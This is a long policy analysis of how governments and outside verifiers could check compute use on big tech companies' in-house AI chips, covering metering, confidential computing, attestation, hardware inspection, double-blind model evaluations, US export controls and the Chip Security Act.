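The meter would show the same total of 4.4 × 10^25 operations whether the pod spent the month training a model or running one for users. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word), and inference takes about two. With a 500-billion-parameter model, the pod could train on about 15 trillion tokens in that month or process about 44 trillion for users.

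To tell a large training run from serving users, a verifier would need to see how the activity changes over time and which chips communicate. The chips in a large training run work in sync for weeks and exchange results at every step, while demand from users rises and falls during the day. Wongpanich and colleagues divide Google's fleet by the number of chips a job requests and by whether it is training, answering users as they wait, or processing large batches. Google therefore has this information for its own jobs.

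Where the operator counts the traffic depends on the chip. On Meta's MTIA 300, the network connections sit inside the chip's package. According to Meta (2026), the host processor takes no further part in the communication after handing over the instructions. A counter on the host would miss that traffic, so Meta would have to count it on the chip or at the network switches.

Power draw can also reveal training. In slides for the Hot Chips conference, Google (2025) showed that large training runs can make a site's power draw jump by megawatts within seconds or even milliseconds. Someone outside the building could notice swings of that size. But the swings also cause problems for the data center, so Ironwood has hardware and software to smooth them out, which makes power draw a less useful sign of training.

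Training now includes a lot of work that looks like inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from those that score well. Google increased the computation it used for reinforcement learning in Gemini 2.5. It also trains its smaller models on predictions that a larger model must first produce. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's total computation, so a verifier could not discard everything that looks like inference. The verifier would have to find out whether the answers went to users or were used for training.

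A pod's total operations don't show whether it did one large run or many small ones. A total of 4.4 × 10^25 could come from 44 runs of 10^24 each, none of which would come near the European threshold. The operator's job records would show the difference, since each job has its own set of chips and, on TPU v4, exclusive use of the links between them. Billing records would show which customer paid. Conversely, a meter that reported on each site separately would have counted the Gemini 2.5 run as several smaller ones, because the run extended over several data centers.

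A customer who wanted to hide a large run could stop after 9 × 10^24 operations, save the model and continue under another account or with another cloud company, so that each job looked small. The saved copies would show that the jobs belonged together, but customers want to keep those files from the operator.

### What confidential computing hides

Confidential computing is meant to hide such files, the customer's program and the customer's data from the operator. If it works, the operator can also no longer estimate the number of operations from the program or compare checksums of intermediate results.

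Confidential computing can also affect a meter on the chip. Accelerators have performance counters, which record events such as instructions and memory accesses. Detailed counts can reveal something about the program, so Nvidia's H100 turns its counters off in confidential mode. It is unclear how Google will handle this on the TPU 8tx. A chip could keep the detailed counts inside its protected area and release only a rounded total once a day, which would reveal much less to an operator about a customer's model.

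The operator would still know a good deal, because it has to assign the job to machines, cool them, carry the data and bill the customer.

| Measurement | Does the operator still have it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and physical links | Yes | Which chips are in the building |
| Account, number of chips and hours | Yes | An upper limit on each customer's computation |
| Power and temperature | Yes | Roughly how hard the chips are working |
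| Hardware faults | Mostly; silent errors are harder to find | Which machines need repair |
| Network traffic | Volume, timing and destination, but not content | Which chips work together, and sometimes whether they are training |
| Count of operations | Only if the chip releases a total | How close a run is to a threshold |
| Program, number format and model size | No | – |
| Saved models and intermediate results | No | – |

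Confidential computing is therefore compatible with location and inventory checks and with an upper limit on computation, but it conflicts with checking what the chips are used for. Traffic and power readings may also become less informative, because a cautious customer could ask for dummy traffic to disguise the pattern of its work. A bank would see this as better protection, but it would deprive a treaty inspector of one of the few remaining clues to whether the chips were training models.

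The customer could fill some of the gap. Its software has access to the model's size and number format, so it could report the total number of operations from inside the protected area, with an attestation of the program that calculated it. The operator could then use its remaining measurements to check whether the report was plausible. For example, if a customer rented a full Ironwood pod for 30 days and reported only 10^24 operations, it would be claiming to have used less than 1% of the pod's peak capacity. That would be hard to believe if the pod had drawn close to 10 megawatts all month.

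## Why a company's own evidence may not convince an outside verifier

Comparing a customer's report with the operator's power readings works only if the two are not colluding to deceive the verifier. When Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, the customer and the operator are the same company. Google also designed the chip and controls the keys used to authenticate it. It could add a meter to the TPU without anyone's permission, but the verifier would receive every reading through Google.

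Commercial attestation relies on the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer being different companies, which is not the case for in-house accelerators. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that an enclave, a hardware-isolated area in which a program runs, protects its user unless the two companies collude. The cloud company has the chip in its building but cannot forge its signature, while the manufacturer could certify a false key but does not run the machine. Google runs the TPUs in its own cloud and could also certify a false key for them.

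### Who could falsify what

How much this matters depends on who uses the chip. The table compares an AI developer that rents Nvidia chips from an independent cloud company, Anthropic renting TPUs from Google, and Google training Gemini. Each cell names whoever could make the claim look true if it were false.

| Claim | Nvidia chips in an independent cloud | TPUs rented to Anthropic | TPUs used for Gemini |
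|---|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine and runs approved firmware | Nvidia | Google | Google |
| The operator has declared all its chips | The cloud company, though Nvidia's sales records might expose it | Google, though its suppliers' records might expose it | Google, though its suppliers' records might expose it |
| The developer used this many chips for this long | The cloud company and the developer together | Google and Anthropic together | Google |
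| The chips ran the declared program (if attestation covers it) | The developer, with Nvidia's help | Anthropic, with Google's help | Google |

Anthropic and Google compete in AI models, so Google has little incentive to help Anthropic hide a large training run. But Anthropic is also a customer worth tens of billions of dollars, which gives Google a reason not to ask awkward questions. Independent clouds such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda are not fully independent either, since Nvidia is a key investor in all three.

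For Gemini, the best outside evidence may come from the supply chain. TSMC has records of how many TPUs it has manufactured, and Broadcom of how many it has helped deliver. A verifier with access to both sets of records could compare them with the number of chips Google declared.

A second company helps much less if one government can give orders to both. Let p be the chance that a company would falsify evidence on its own initiative, and g the chance that its government would order it to. If one company controls all the evidence, the chance of a successful deception is

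g + (1 − g)p

If two companies would have to cheat together, and each decides independently, the chance is

g + (1 − g)p²

Suppose p is 5%. A bank that does not worry about government orders can set g to zero, so adding a second company reduces its risk from 5% to 0.25%. A Chinese inspector might set g at 3%, in which case adding a second American company reduces the risk only from 7.9% to 3.2%. These figures are invented, but for any value of p, the risk cannot fall below g while every company answers to the same government.

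### Deception by an employee, a company or a state

Google's Private AI Compute, a service for sensitive requests from phones, is meant to withstand a rogue employee. According to NCC Group's review for Google, it does not try to stop stronger attackers because the chip has to work on readable data, so the chip's designer could always build in a hidden way to copy that data out. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but AI inference takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks they can handle. NCC Group concluded that users have to trust the hardware vendor. A verifier has the same problem with a meter, because the designer could secretly make it give false readings.

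Physical access is another limit. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud company that inspected an enclave's memory would find only encrypted data. But Intel and AMD have both said they don't promise protection against some attacks that require physical access to the server. A commercial customer can usually accept that, since the cloud company guards its buildings and would lose business if it tampered with customers' machines.

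A treaty inspector cannot rely on the data center's guards, because they work for the party under inspection. The operator could have months of undisturbed access to the chips and help from its country's intelligence agencies. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes both tamper-resistant and tamper-evident hardware as very difficult to achieve against a determined state. It adds that no civilian AI data center is currently thought able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities.

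The inspector also must prove more than a customer does, because valid statements from a thousand declared machines do not rule out forbidden work on an undeclared one.

A company's own evidence is a serious problem mainly for verifiers who cannot punish the company for lying. An export authority can punish lying, so it may accept much weaker evidence. Tax offices accept returns that taxpayers fill in themselves because they can audit the returns and punish fraud. The Commerce Department could treat Google's location reports the same way, since it has legal power over Google and mainly suspects other people of smuggling.

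### Checking the software

A cloud company can let someone else check its attestation statements, as Google already does with Intel for one Google service. An independent checker would catch a machine with outdated or unapproved firmware even if Google preferred to ignore it. But the checker needs a list of the keys that belong to genuine chips, and for TPUs that list would come from Google. If Google added a key that belonged to no TPU, an ordinary computer holding that key could pass as a TPU.

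To prevent that, an outsider would have to watch the keys enter the chips at the factory, or at least watch the operator install the chips. Harack and colleagues suggest both precautions for a related check, in which each chip answers a verifier's challenge every few seconds. The operator would then have little time to take a chip offline and alter it, unless someone had already copied its key.

A verifier who has only a hash can confirm that the machine runs some fixed program, but cannot tell what the program does. If the firmware's source code is public and its build is reproducible, anyone can compile the code and get exactly the same file, and so the same hash. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person who rebuilds the program and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

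The lowest layers of firmware on Intel and AMD processors remain secret. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable partly because every user of the hardware gets the same code, so an operator cannot use it against a particular victim. That argument is weaker for an in-house accelerator such as the TPU, because Google writes the firmware and could give its own Gemini machines a version that nobody else receives. Reproducible builds would also require Google to show its source code to at least a few reviewers, though it could do so under a confidentiality agreement.

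A security review commissioned by the company may not convince an outside verifier, even though reviewers can find flaws the company missed. Google commissioned NCC Group to review Private AI Compute, gave it documentation and directed it to the relevant code. The reviewers examined one fixed version of the library that encrypts users' sessions, and they noted limits to their coverage of several components. Such findings apply only to the versions reviewed. Meta updates its MTIA firmware so often that a review could be out of date within weeks.

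States would probably insist on their own reviewers. Harack and colleagues suggest that rival governments develop the verification software together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear inspections, or publish it and pay anyone who finds a serious flaw.

### Inspecting and sealing the hardware

Software checks depend on the chip matching its stated design. Inspectors could take chips at random and examine them in a laboratory, but an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. Harack and colleagues know of no way to map them without destroying the chip. Even the destructive method, which images and removes one layer at a time, may not be practical.

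Suppose it does work. If an operator has altered a fraction f of its chips and inspectors examine n of them, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is approximately

1 − (1 − f)^n

An operator could make its meters report only half the true computation by altering half its chips to report nothing. Inspecting ten chips at random would then reveal at least one altered chip 99.9% of the time. If the operator altered only 1% of the 9,216 chips in an Ironwood pod, inspectors would need to examine about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one, destroying $7.5 million worth of hardware at $25,000 per chip. If one altered chip were enough for the deception, inspecting 300 would find it only about 3% of the time. Random inspection therefore suits metering, where a large deception requires many altered chips, but is much less useful against espionage, where one may be enough.

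The calculation also assumes that inspectors can recognize an altered chip. If the company that designed the chips had put a false meter into every one, they would all look alike, and the only design to compare them with would come from that company. Inspectors would have to understand the circuit well enough to find the deception in the design.

Counting chips is easier than examining them. Harack and colleagues expect that an inspector touring a data center would see the equipment and its connections but learn few secrets. Inspectors visited much more sensitive sites under the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. But the world already has millions of AI chips, and inspectors cannot keep returning to all of them. Harack and colleagues would use inspectors for a full initial check, small reinspections after repairs or when the verifier suspects something,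 and occasional random visits.

Seals could show whether anyone had touched the hardware between visits. In one low-tech method, the verifier fixes glitter to a part and photographs the pattern, which is very hard to recreate.

In 2024, James Petrie and colleagues set out a more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which puts checking hardware and the accelerator together in a secure enclosure. The checking hardware can enforce an agreed rule on the accelerator, and some versions block forbidden computations or destroy themselves. Harack and colleagues value the idea because the verifier no longer has to trust the accelerator. A TPU could do the heavy computation while a much simpler chip, which both sides can examine, monitors its inputs and outputs.

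The simpler chip could come from an older factory, where rival states could jointly watch its production without seeing the most valuable trade secrets. Several parties could also each supply a device with its own root of trust. To deceive the verifier, an operator would then have to defeat all of them without any recording a discrepancy.

The enclosure would still have to resist tampering by a state, which nobody has shown to be possible. The operator also has to be sure that the other side's device is not spying on it. Repairs would be another difficulty, because machines in a large pod fail often and any repair inside a sealed machine would give the operator a legitimate reason to break the seal. An inspector would have to attend, or the operator would have to leave failed machines alone until the next visit.

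### Measuring outside the chip

A verifier could instead monitor the network that connects the chips. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that uses cryptographic commitments, which are hashes that someone hands over now to prove later what the original data was.

1. Equipment in the data center's network records the traffic and calculates a hash for each part of it.
2. The equipment sends the hashes to the verifier, while the data stays with the operator.
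3. The verifier later selects a few parts, and the operator reveals them inside a neutral data center that both sides have built and guard together.
4. Software in the neutral data center confirms that the revealed data matches the hashes, checks whether the computation followed the rules, and releases only the answer.

The operator must commit itself before it knows which parts the verifier will choose, so it cannot prepare a clean version of only those parts. Harack and colleagues think such equipment might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy. New functions on the accelerator itself would need several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips. But they say the difficulty and cost of recording traffic on this scale need more research.

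The scheme requires proof that no traffic bypasses the recording equipment, which becomes harder to provide as transmitters get smaller. Another difficulty is that Google also designs the network inside a TPU pod, so the verifier would need Google's help to connect to it.

In-house chips could also make the neutral data center's work harder. Different accelerators round numbers slightly differently, so checking a TPU calculation exactly might require TPUs, which only Google designs. The verifier could accept small differences instead, but would then need to know how large a difference rounding alone can cause.

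Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules about data center computations today but probably could after five years of serious effort. One of their two main approaches uses the confidential computing already available on leading chips, including Nvidia's, and the other uses network equipment. They suggest running both, so that a flaw in one root of trust would not ruin the evidence. If states followed this plan, a hyperscaler's control of its buildings and networks could matter more than its ability to redesign a chip, because the hyperscaler could let other parties install their equipment without persuading a separate data center owner.

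### Apple's system on Google Cloud

Apple has dealt with a commercial version of this problem. It originally ran Private Cloud Compute on its own chips in its own data centers. In 2026 it announced that Google would run part of the system, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026). Apple now had to assure iPhone owners that their data was safe on hardware it neither designed nor controlled.

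Apple divided the proof for Private Cloud Compute among Intel, Nvidia and Google, which all supply security hardware for the system. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that, for any component that could leak users' data if someone compromised it, the attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Google therefore cannot vouch for such a component alone.

Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. Apple can add entries but cannot quietly change old ones, so a machine swapped in by somebody would be missing from the ledger. Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved. The company promised to publish the programs and let researchers test live machines, much as it gave auditors and selected researchers early access to the original system. When Apple announced the protections, it was still introducing them and planned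 to finish over the summer. It is unclear whether all of them are now in place.

The system gives an iPhone evidence that its request is going to a machine running software Apple approved. Researchers can examine that software for flaws. A foreign government would learn much less, because the ledger covers only the machines in Google's fleet that serve Apple and does not record how much computation they do. A government that suspected Apple itself would also gain little from Apple's approval of the software. All four companies are American, which leaves g in the formula above unchanged.

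Apple's arrangement shows that an important enough customer can get a hyperscaler to accept other companies' roots of trust alongside its own. If Apple wanted the same assurance on TPUs, a second company would have to supply a root of trust for them.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind evaluation

Google has also let outsiders test one of its models without either side revealing its secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the work in August for Google DeepMind, the company's AI research arm, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Evaluators want to hide their test questions, because a model trained on them will get a misleadingly high score, and Google wants to hide its model's weights. In an ordinary evaluation, one side has to trust the other with its secret.

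The evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on Google Cloud, in a protected machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 GPU. Under the procedure, each side checks a signed statement about the machine's software before sending in its secret material. PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined, runs code only after both sides approve it.

AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, used questions from the benchmark organization MLCommons that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

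Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators still had to trust Google in several ways. Google's services both signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders could not reproduce the builds of the protected machine's operating system, because Google's private signing keys go into them.

The method also lets each side black out sensitive code if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out. Gemini's code depended on Google's own functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering work. Some of the code was therefore neither inspected nor limited to approved functions, a gap that AVERI knew about and accepted.

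The pilot gave AVERI and the Singaporean institute good evidence that Google had not seen their questions. It is unclear whether they could confirm that the weights in the protected machine were the ones Google serves to the public. A company could deceive an evaluator by submitting a better-behaved model. The evaluator could guard against this by comparing a hash of the tested weights with hashes from the machines that serve customers, but it would need trustworthy attestation from those machines too.

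A treaty inspector could use a similar arrangement to test a model without taking its weights out of the country. Singapore's participation is encouraging because a national institute accepted evidence from a foreign company's data center. But the institute risked only some test questions, while a state that wrongly trusted a rival under a treaty could lose much more. The evaluation also provided no evidence about how Google had trained the model or how many chips it had used.

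In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried the same software using only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset. The 2026 pilot protected real secrets but ran on a single GPU, and Trask and colleagues name large clusters as the next step. They put the slowdown from the protection at less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review were a larger obstacle than the slowdown.

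## Export law and the companies' lobbying on chip bills

Google volunteered for the double-blind pilot. It has less choice under export law, because the US government can withhold permission to ship a chip abroad until the company meets the government's conditions. This power covers Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's chips.

### Which chips need a licence

American export controls on AI chips depend mainly on total processing performance (TPP), a score based on a chip's speed and number format. The most tightly controlled category includes data center chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and at least 5.92 TPP per square millimeter of chip area. The November 2026 rule on remote access left these limits unchanged, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors*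 (2026).

The formula does not depend on who designed the chip or whether it is for sale. The scores below are calculated from speeds the four companies have published. The last column shows how many chips it takes to reach 12 million, the limit in the November rule on computing power for Chinese companies.

| Accelerator | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
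|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 200 (Microsoft) | over 5,000 | over 40,000 | 300 or fewer |
| Ironwood (Google) | 4,610 | 36,900 | about 325 |
| Trainium3 (Amazon) | 2,520 | 20,200 | about 595 |
| MTIA 2i (Meta) | 354 | 2,830 | about 4,240 |

The first three chips score at least four times the 4,800 limit. MTIA 2i, an older chip that ranks posts and advertisements, scores well below it. But it measures only about 421 square millimeters, so it scores 6.7 per square millimeter, which puts it in the same category as the others.

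Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that chip manufacturers need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were on the first list of approved designers, which the Commerce Department published in January 2025. Designers headquartered in countries such as Israel cannot qualify as authorized, so the requirement is a much bigger problem for them.

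### Licences for a company's own data centers

A company can export a chip without selling it. If Google sends a TPU from the United States to its own cloud region in Saudi Arabia, the shipment is an export and needs a licence. The controls can also apply to a TPU shipped there directly from a factory in Taiwan, because it is made with American technology. These country-based requirements do not cover Japan or most of Western Europe.

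Licences for such shipments have come with security conditions. In November 2025, Microsoft said the Commerce Department had allowed it in September to ship chips equivalent to another 60,400 Nvidia A100s to the United Arab Emirates under stricter technical safeguards. Nvidia made the chips, but Microsoft would run them and had to provide the safeguards. It is unclear whether these included any check on the chips' location.

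As of July 2026, the hyperscalers no longer needed individual licences for advanced chips in the Emirates. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* reports that a new rule kept the general licence requirement but exempted a list of approved recipients, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Most Emirati companies have to apply for approval, and BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, considers their compliance capabilities and track record. The local AI company G42 and its subsidiary Core42 received approval for only 270 days, after which they must become "U.S. companies" or apply like the others.

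The November rule exempts American companies in Singapore and four other countries only if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports with detailed product information, according to WilmerHale. These reports are written declarations, the weakest form of verification. BIS says on its website, in *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, that the reporting instructions may change. It could eventually ask for signed location readings as well.

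Exports to China come with heavier conditions. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of some chips, on conditions that include customer checks and independent testing in the United States. To qualify, a chip must have a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Trainium3 would just meet these limits, at about 20,200 and 4,900, while Ironwood exceeds both. But Amazon has announced no plan to sell Trainium in China, and even Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 chips it held licences for.

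A draft rule reported in March 2026 would have gone further on large installations abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that the draft would have given quick approval to shipments of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Operators of medium-sized installations would have had to disclose how they used the equipment and let American officials inspect it on site. CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* reports that the rule might have required investment in American data centers or security guarantees for 200,000 chips or more.

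The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on March 13, and an official said it had only ever been preliminary. The November rule was instead based largely on who uses the computing power.

### When a licence pays for a feature

A verification feature is a pure cost if a company can ship its chips without it. If the government requires the feature for a licence, the company has to weigh that cost against the profit from an entire data center.

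Suppose Google wants to install 10,000 TPUs in Saudi Arabia and expects each to earn $5,000 in profit a year. A feature that costs $50 per chip would add $0.5 million to the project. A year's delay would cost $50 million, so the feature would pay for itself if it brought the licence forward by

$0.5 million ÷ $50 million × 365 ≈ 4 days

The answer changes if Google has to build the feature into every TPU it makes. Adding it to a million chips at $50 each would cost $50 million, as much as the year's delay. Google would therefore want a function that it could add through firmware and enable only on exported chips.

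Google already has an exemption in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, so it would gain almost nothing from the feature there. This means that B_lic, the value of licences in the inequality, is close to zero in those countries.

Location checks could even hurt Google. A non-American cloud company in Singapore needs a licence for chips that Google can use there without one, which gives Google an advantage. Google would lose some of that advantage if a location check persuaded BIS to approve foreign operators quickly. A smaller foreign cloud company has more to gain than an American hyperscaler from a licence that depends on verification.

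### Renting to Chinese companies

The exemption for American companies covers the hardware but not what they do with it afterwards. WilmerHale points out that the November rule's limit on computing power for Chinese companies has no exception for data centers that American companies run. Microsoft could therefore install Maia chips in Singapore without a licence but later need one because of a Chinese customer.

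This makes remote access the part of export law that most directly affects a company renting out chips. According to Holland & Knight, even before November BIS considered a licence necessary when a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing power. That probably explains why Nvidia told data center operators to get at least 51% of their business from elsewhere. The new limit is far stricter for a large site because it is a fixed amount of computing power.

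Splitting work among several sites does not avoid the limit if the sites operate as one. A Chinese tenant with 200 Ironwood chips in Singapore and another 200 in Tokyo would use about 7.4 million units at each site. If a network joined the sites into a single pool, the total of about 14.8 million would exceed the limit.

The rule also extends to customers' customers. Holland & Knight gives the example of a company from outside China that rents computing power and uses it to train a model for a Chinese company. An exporter must obtain information about a foreign data center's customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts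 may not give cloud companies the right to ask for all this information.

Most of the evidence needed would come from company registers, contracts and billing records. A meter on a TPU could show how much computation a tenant did, but not who will receive the model. A location check would help even less, since the chips are where they are supposed to be. A hyperscaler could therefore spend a lot on complying with the rule without adding any verification feature to its chips.

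The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS previously advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its rules, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over such access. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the bill would let the Commerce Department require a licence when remote use of a chip could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy.

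The bill has not become law, so a company could argue in court that BIS has exceeded its powers. Congress may strengthen the agency's position with another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, which also has provisions against Chinese companies using foreign data centers. The White House added such provisions itself, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

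### What the Chip Security Act would require

None of the rules above requires location verification for chips. The Chip Security Act would require it for exported chips. The version introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before anyone exported them or moved them between or within foreign countries. It used the existing export categories, so it would have covered TPUs, Trainium chips, and servers that contain them.

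The original text allowed the mechanism to use software, firmware, hardware or a physical device, provided the technique was feasible and appropriate when the bill became law. For example, the mechanism could have measured how long signals took to travel between a chip and known servers.

Export licence holders would also have had to tell BIS promptly about credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering. The bill did not require meters or a function to shut chips down, but it told the government to study additional security mechanisms within a year, and the Commerce Department could have made some of those compulsory later. That possibility would not reassure foreign customers who see a location check as the first step toward a kill switch.

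The original bill would apply even to a company that ships chips only to itself if the chips go abroad, because the duty depended on export rather than sale. A Maia chip would need a location check before Microsoft could send it to its own data center in Ireland, but not if Microsoft ran it in Iowa. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who supports the bill, described its aim similarly, saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged."

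The version now before Congress seems to be more flexible. Eastland writes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that it would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. The inventory option could matter a great deal to a hyperscaler such as Google, which already keeps a database of its machines. If the Commerce Department accepted that database as inventory monitoring, Google could comply in its own foreign data centers without changing the TPU.

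Google would find it harder to do the same with the TPUs it sells, because the customer controls the building and may not want to share its records. A location check on the chip might be simpler than arranging access to every customer's inventory. The law could therefore lead Google to add verification features to the chips it sells abroad while leaving those in its own data centers mostly unchanged. It is unclear whether the final text exempts American companies' own sites, as the November rule does for some countries.

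### The bill's progress by December 2026

The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is inclusion in the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A House committee took up the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The Senate later included it in its version of the defense bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. As of November 23, the House's version had no comparable provisions, according to Kasanmascheff, so the two chambers had to negotiate the difference.

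A scandal at Nvidia helped the bill's supporters. The Korea Times reports that after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, admitted to a personal relationship that raised questions about the company's compliance with export controls, sponsors of all three bills urged Congress to keep them in the final defense bill. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, wrote that it was "time to get it across the finish line". Huang then resigned, but Nvidia reinstated him on November 23. According to Kasanmascheff, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, cited Huang's return as another reason for Congress to act on chip exports.

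On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval negotiators needed to include the bills in the final defense package, according to Eastland's unnamed sources. The sources said the bills had changed very little in the negotiations. The Trump administration had discussed the bills with lawmakers without endorsing them, but the bills were now past the stage at which the White House usually lobbies for final changes. As of early December, the Chip Security Act was therefore likely to become law, but Congress still had to vote on the package.

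### What the GAIN AI Act fight showed

The GAIN AI Act, an earlier bill, gives clearer evidence of what the hyperscalers want from Congress. It would have required American chip companies to serve buyers in the United States before selling advanced chips to China. Microsoft supported it publicly, and the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that officials at Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff they supported it too.

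With the White House's support, Nvidia led a successful effort to keep the chip bill out of that year's defense bill. MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions* confirms that the final agreement left it out. Senator Jim Banks, the chip bill's sponsor, later told Huang at a hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it.

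Microsoft and Amazon buy very large numbers of Nvidia chips, which are scarce. If Nvidia has to offer a chip to American buyers first, Microsoft has a better chance of getting it. Nvidia would rather choose its own customers, because competition between American and Chinese buyers helps keep its prices high. These interests explain both sides' positions, whatever they think about national security.

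The bill concerned the order in which customers could buy chips. It would not have required Microsoft's Maia or Amazon's Trainium chips to report their location or how much computation they had done, so a company could support it and still refuse every verification feature that researchers have proposed.

A hyperscaler that wants more chips for itself could oppose location verification. If location checks convinced the government that exported chips would stay where they were supposed to be, it might approve more exports, leaving fewer Nvidia chips for American buyers. But checks that stopped smuggling would also make some chips available to lawful customers. Smugglers probably take far fewer chips than looser licensing could release for export, but nobody knows either quantity well.

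The hyperscalers' interests have also changed since 2025. Google now sells TPUs and Amazon plans to sell Trainium chips, so a new law that put American buyers first could restrict their exports as well as Nvidia's. For now they would lose little revenue, because they sell almost no accelerators in China.

### Who has spoken about tracking

Opposition is the best-documented industry position on the Chip Security Act. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026), John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), said the trade group could not support compulsory mechanisms that were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". He also warned that rushed legislation could undermine trust in American chips around the world.

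Feasibility is less of a concern for chips in a hyperscaler's own data centers than for chips that a merchant vendor sells. Google controls the buildings where most of its TPUs run, whereas Nvidia has to locate chips that may have passed through several resellers. The concern about trust applies more to Google, especially now that it sells TPUs and promises foreign governments local control over their clouds.

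Nvidia has since made the first concern harder to defend. On November 30, it announced that smaller AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits. Eastland notes that Nvidia belonged to the industry group that had doubted whether tracking was possible.

It is unclear where Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta stand on the Chip Security Act. Even complete public silence would be weak evidence that they support it, because companies often leave unpopular lobbying to a trade association. The association's opposition is also weak evidence of any one member's view, because its members have different businesses and one with little to lose from the bill may let the others object.

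Microsoft's support for the GAIN AI Act shows that a hyperscaler will publicly back a chip bill that helps its business even if Nvidia opposes it. A similar endorsement of the Chip Security Act would be much stronger evidence than silence, particularly if the company accepted location checks on its own chips as well as Nvidia's.

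## Whether these companies could adopt verification features first

A hyperscaler could add a location check to its own chips without waiting for Congress. It could begin with reports drawn from records it already keeps, then change the firmware and server boards, and eventually change the chip. Each later step would make the evidence harder to fake, but it would also take longer and require more companies to agree.

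### Reports from existing records

Google could start with software that extracts a few figures from its databases, such as the number of accelerators at each site, the hours they ran, the power they drew and the size of the jobs. Most of the effort would go into agreeing on what to count. For example, Google and the verifier would have to decide whether a machine awaiting repair still counts, and whether Google or Anthropic reports a pod that Anthropic rents.

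Broadcom and TSMC would have no say, because the chip would not change. Customers might have a say, because their contracts may not let Google disclose how much computation they did. Google could avoid this problem by reporting only on its own jobs at first. Meta has no outside tenants on MTIA, so it could report on every chip from the start.

A few months seems realistic for this stage, though that is a guess. It doesn't depend on any company's chip release cycle.

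Outsiders could learn a lot from even a crude report. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power the leading AI developers use. It measures this in H100 equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its capacity over time. It reported this as electrical power, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had between 1.25 and 2.2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Its range for Google DeepMind is much wider, from 1.0 to 2.5 million. If people believed the figure, Google could remove much of that uncertainty by publishing one number.

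### Changes to firmware and server boards

New firmware could make each accelerator respond to location challenges or release a signed total of its operations once a day. A new server board could carry a root of trust from a second company, as Apple's system on Google Cloud does. The operator could also install equipment that records network traffic.

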